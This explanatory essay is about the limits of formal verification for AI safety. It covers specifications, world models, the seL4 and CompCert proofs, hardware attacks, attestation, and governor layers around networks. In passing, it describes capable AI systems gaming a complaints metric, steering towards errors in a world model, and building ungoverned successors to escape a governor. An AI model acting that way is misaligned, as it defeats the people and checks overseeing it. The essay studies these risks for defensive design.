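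Nobody knows how to write a complete specification of "never kill a human". *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) considers a system that can reliably recognise humans and has a list of forbidden methods of killing, such as weapons and poisons. The list can never be complete, and a system that gains something from a death will look for a method that isn't on it. A more abstract rule, "do not be the cause of a human's death", covers every method but requires a definition of "cause".

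Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do next. A designer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* is harmful, but would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until a capable system starts to optimise it. The system can then reduce complaints without reducing harm.

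One approach is to start with rules that people can state exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without valid credentials, DNA synthesisers that can't make certain listed pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted area. They also point out that a rule for a whole system can be easier to write than rules for its parts. For example, nobody can define precisely which images show a pedestrian, but "the car must not touch anyone" is much closer to a usable specification.

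These rules are valuable, but they cover only what somebody thought to list. This limit matters more as AI systems take over the work of proving, because what people have to trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", Ammann writes. The programme is therefore also developing ways for people to examine specifications, such as having AI search for cases that a specification handles badly.

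### From outputs to effects

Suppose an AI system heats and cools a tank of chemicals. Let x be the difference, in degrees, between the tank's temperature and its target. Each minute, half of the difference disappears on its own and the AI system adds u degrees, where a negative u means cooling:

x_new = x/2 + u.

The limiter, a few lines of ordinary code, keeps u between −1 and 1. If x is between −2 and 2, then x/2 is between −1 and 1, so x_new is again between −2 and 2. A tank that starts within 2 degrees of its target therefore stays within 2 degrees forever, whatever the AI system does.

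The equation is a world model. From the code alone, we can prove only that u stays between −1 and 1, which isn't enough to determine how hot the tank will get. If somebody insulates the tank so that only a tenth of the difference disappears each minute, the equation becomes x_new = 0.9x + u. An AI system that always chooses u = 1 will then bring the tank close to 10 degrees above its target. The original proof contains no mistake, but it no longer applies to this tank.

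Jilk distinguishes an agent's intentions, its actions and their consequences, and warns that a proof about one doesn't carry over to the next. For example, a robot might have an internal component that outputs either "choose a good action" or "choose a bad action". Its developers can easily prove that the component always outputs "choose a good action". The robot then has provably good intentions, but the rest of the robot determines what it does. To extend a proof from actions to consequences, the developers would need a model of the physical world and the people in it. Jilk concludes that nobody can guarantee good outcomes from a general AI.

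Critics have concentrated on the most ambitious examples. Tegmark and Omohundro want design software to release only molecules that are "provably safe for humans". *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, argues that this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so nobody could write the necessary world model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

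A weaker rule avoids most of this. A synthesiser could refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from a safety board, and a proof could show that its control program never starts work without a valid signature. The biologists on the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and the proof wouldn't cover their mistakes.

Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty. The designer of the tank could assume only that between 10% and 50% of the difference disappears each minute. The guarantee then holds with or without the insulation, but it weakens from 2 degrees to 10. A model of people could similarly allow a range of behaviour, and the proof would have to show that the system is safe for all of it. But if the range includes everything people might do with a chatbot's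 answers, almost no useful chatbot could be proved safe.

They also show how a small chance of error in the model affects the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.0001, the bound is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000. It also holds only if ε is accurate for the situations the agent brings about. A capable agent that benefits from errors in the model may steer towards them, and an error rate measured in ordinary conditions would then be far too low.

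Another reply is that accurate world models must be possible if an AI system can be dangerous, because it can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably. But a safety proof has to cover every route to harm, while an attacker needs to understand only one. The system's understanding of the world may also be in a form that people can't inspect.

The strongest reply from the framework's defenders is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Critics can accept this, but *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that the framework only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. The talk recommends putting the effort into identifying threats directly instead.

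### What seL4 and CompCert left unproved

Proofs about software also depend on a trusted base, which includes the proof checker, the compiler, the hardware and the proof's models of them.

The seL4 microkernel is a very small operating-system core. The verification researcher Gerwin Klein led the proof that its code does exactly what its specification requires. This means the code never crashes or writes outside its own memory. In 2009 Klein's team reported that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and the proof about 200,000 lines. The kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and write, and the proof took about 20, including the development of new tools.

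The first proof of the seL4 kernel's correctness assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 600 lines of assembly code were correct. A later proof compared the compiled program with the C code, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted. The hardware assumption was false for some processors. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory. The developers of seL4, like those of other kernels, had to add a workaround, even though the verified code met its specification.

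CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the original program. The compiler and proof together took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah reported that they had tested C compilers on randomly generated programs and found several errors in CompCert, all outside the proof. Some were in an early stage of the compiler that nobody had verified. Another involved a PowerPC instruction that accepts offsets only from −32,768 to 32,767, to which CompCert gave an offset of −44,432. The proof did not rule this out because its model of the processor omitted the limit.

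The verified part did very well. After CompCert's developers fixed the errors, tests using six years of computing time found no program that the new version compiled wrongly, while every other compiler in the study compiled some programs wrongly. According to Ammann, seL4 also withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. So a proof can remove most of the errors it covers, leaving attackers to look for weaknesses it doesn't cover.

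Attackers can also exploit the hardware that runs the program. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads the same rows of a memory chip until bits in neighbouring rows flip. A flipped bit in LEGAL could make the chess program PLAY output an illegal move, even though the proof about its code is correct.

Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want proofs for the hardware too, starting with simple components and the physics behind them. Sensors would detect tampering and trigger the deletion of secret keys. These measures would make many attacks harder, but a proof about a chip covers only a model of it. CompCert's missing limit shows how easily such a model can omit something, even when it describes only a processor's published instructions.

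### Is the running program the one in the proof?

In the original form of proof-carrying code, the recipient checks a program and then runs that same program. An agent may instead run on somebody else's computers. Suppose a company publishes a chatbot's code with a valid proof that it never reveals its users' messages. A customer who types into a web page can't tell whether the company is running the program that the proof covers. Ammann lists this among the research programme's open problems.

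Special hardware can provide evidence that the company is running the verified program. The processor holds a secret key, computes a short fingerprint of the program it has loaded, and signs the fingerprint together with a random number from the customer. The customer compares the fingerprint with that of the verified program. The random number prevents the company from reusing an old signature. Tegmark and Omohundro mention Apple's and Intel's secure chips as early steps towards such hardware.

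The customer must then trust the chip's manufacturer and the secrecy of the key. In 2018 researchers extracted such keys from Intel processors, which would have let them sign fingerprints for programs that weren't running. A genuine signature also doesn't show what other machines the company operates, so the same messages could pass through an unverified program first. Regular site inspections would help, but inspectors can make mistakes and companies may refuse to let them in.

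### Proofs about a learned network

If the AI system that controls the tank is a neural network, the guarantee of 2 degrees doesn't depend on its weights. But a network that always outputs 1 would hold the tank close to 2 degrees above its target. To show that the network does its job, somebody has to prove something about the network itself, for example that

|u(x) + x/2| ≤ 0.1 for every x between −2 and 2.

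According to the equation, the temperature will then be within 0.1 degrees of the target after the first minute and stay there. Current tools could check this for a small network, and the network here has only one input.

| Claim | What the proof has to cover |
|---|---|
| The heater never receives an instruction outside −1 to 1 | The limiter |
| The temperature stays within 2 degrees of the target | The limiter and the equation |
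| The temperature stays within 0.1 degrees after the first minute | The network, the limiter and the equation |

Proofs about large language models are much harder to obtain. *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes even a model with a few billion weights as far too large for useful verification. Some facts about such a model are easy to prove, such as that it gives each possible next word a probability between 0 and 1. But this follows from the last step of the calculation, so it would also be true of a model with random weights.

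The talk also warns against treating a computer's numbers as real numbers. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 equals 0, because the computer has no room for the last digit of 10^16 + 1 and rounds it away. A program that performs BAD if this result is 0 can be proved safe when its numbers are treated as real numbers, but it performs BAD on the actual machine. A careful proof can include the rounding or leave a margin for it, but this takes more work.

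For more complicated controllers, Ammann hopes to train neural networks that supply certificates. A certificate can be a quantity that falls at every step until the system reaches a safe state, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Finding such a quantity is difficult, but checking that it always falls can be much easier. The check still relies on a model of the system, so this works better for a power grid than for a conversation, which is harder to model.

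Tegmark and Omohundro expect to avoid the problem by not deploying neural networks at all. AI systems would use networks to discover methods, then rewrite the methods as ordinary programs with proofs. *Provably Safe AI* describes a small success, in which an automatic tool turned a network that had learned to add into a Python program. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. That proof covers the Python program, and would apply to the network only if somebody also proved that the two always agree.

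Addition is an easy case because people already know how to program it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* illustrates how much the method could lose with the example of a physicist who can write a program that steers a rocket, but not one that recognises the physicist's own mother by the method the brain uses. Systems built only from knowledge rewritten as code might lack many of the abilities that make neural networks useful. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worry that turning all of a system's knowledge into code may require human-level AI, which would then exist before the method meant to make it safe.

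### Proofs about a layer around the network

The limiter is an example of what Jilk calls a "deontological governor", a simple layer that restricts what a network can do. The governor works like the output filter that Melo and colleagues proposed, but checks the agent's actions. Developers can verify it once and keep it while the agent learns, as long as the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

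The rules must always leave the governor a permitted action. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 6 metres per second every second, needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. If the only rule is "don't hit the obstacle" and the governor first intervenes 20 metres away, the car has broken no rule yet, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. The rule has to require the car to always keep enough distance to stop.

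Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar design for self-driving cars. A learned system normally drives, and a simple backup controller takes over when a monitor detects danger or signs that the world model no longer fits. Designers can prove that the backup stops the car in time without proving anything about how the learned system chooses its route. But the proof assumes that the monitor has the obstacle's correct location. If the monitor relies on a neural network that fails to recognise a pedestrian, the backup never takes over.

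A layer between a software agent's model and its tools could guarantee that the agent runs only commands from a fixed list or never sends data outside a company's network. It couldn't guarantee that the agent's advice is honest or that a program it writes is harmless, because those depend on what the permitted outputs mean and how people use them. Gumbau Mezquita argues that such layers and proof-carrying code always sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. The limiter sacrifices generality, because it would block a sudden burst of cooling even in an emergency that required it.

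The layer also restricts only actions that pass through it. An agent that can write and run programs on other machines could build a successor without a governor. Jilk suggests requiring every successor to keep the same governor, which would limit how much successors could change their sensors and actions. The original governor would have to determine from the agent's individual actions whether it was building a successor and installing the governor correctly. Jilk doubts that any procedure can always decide this.
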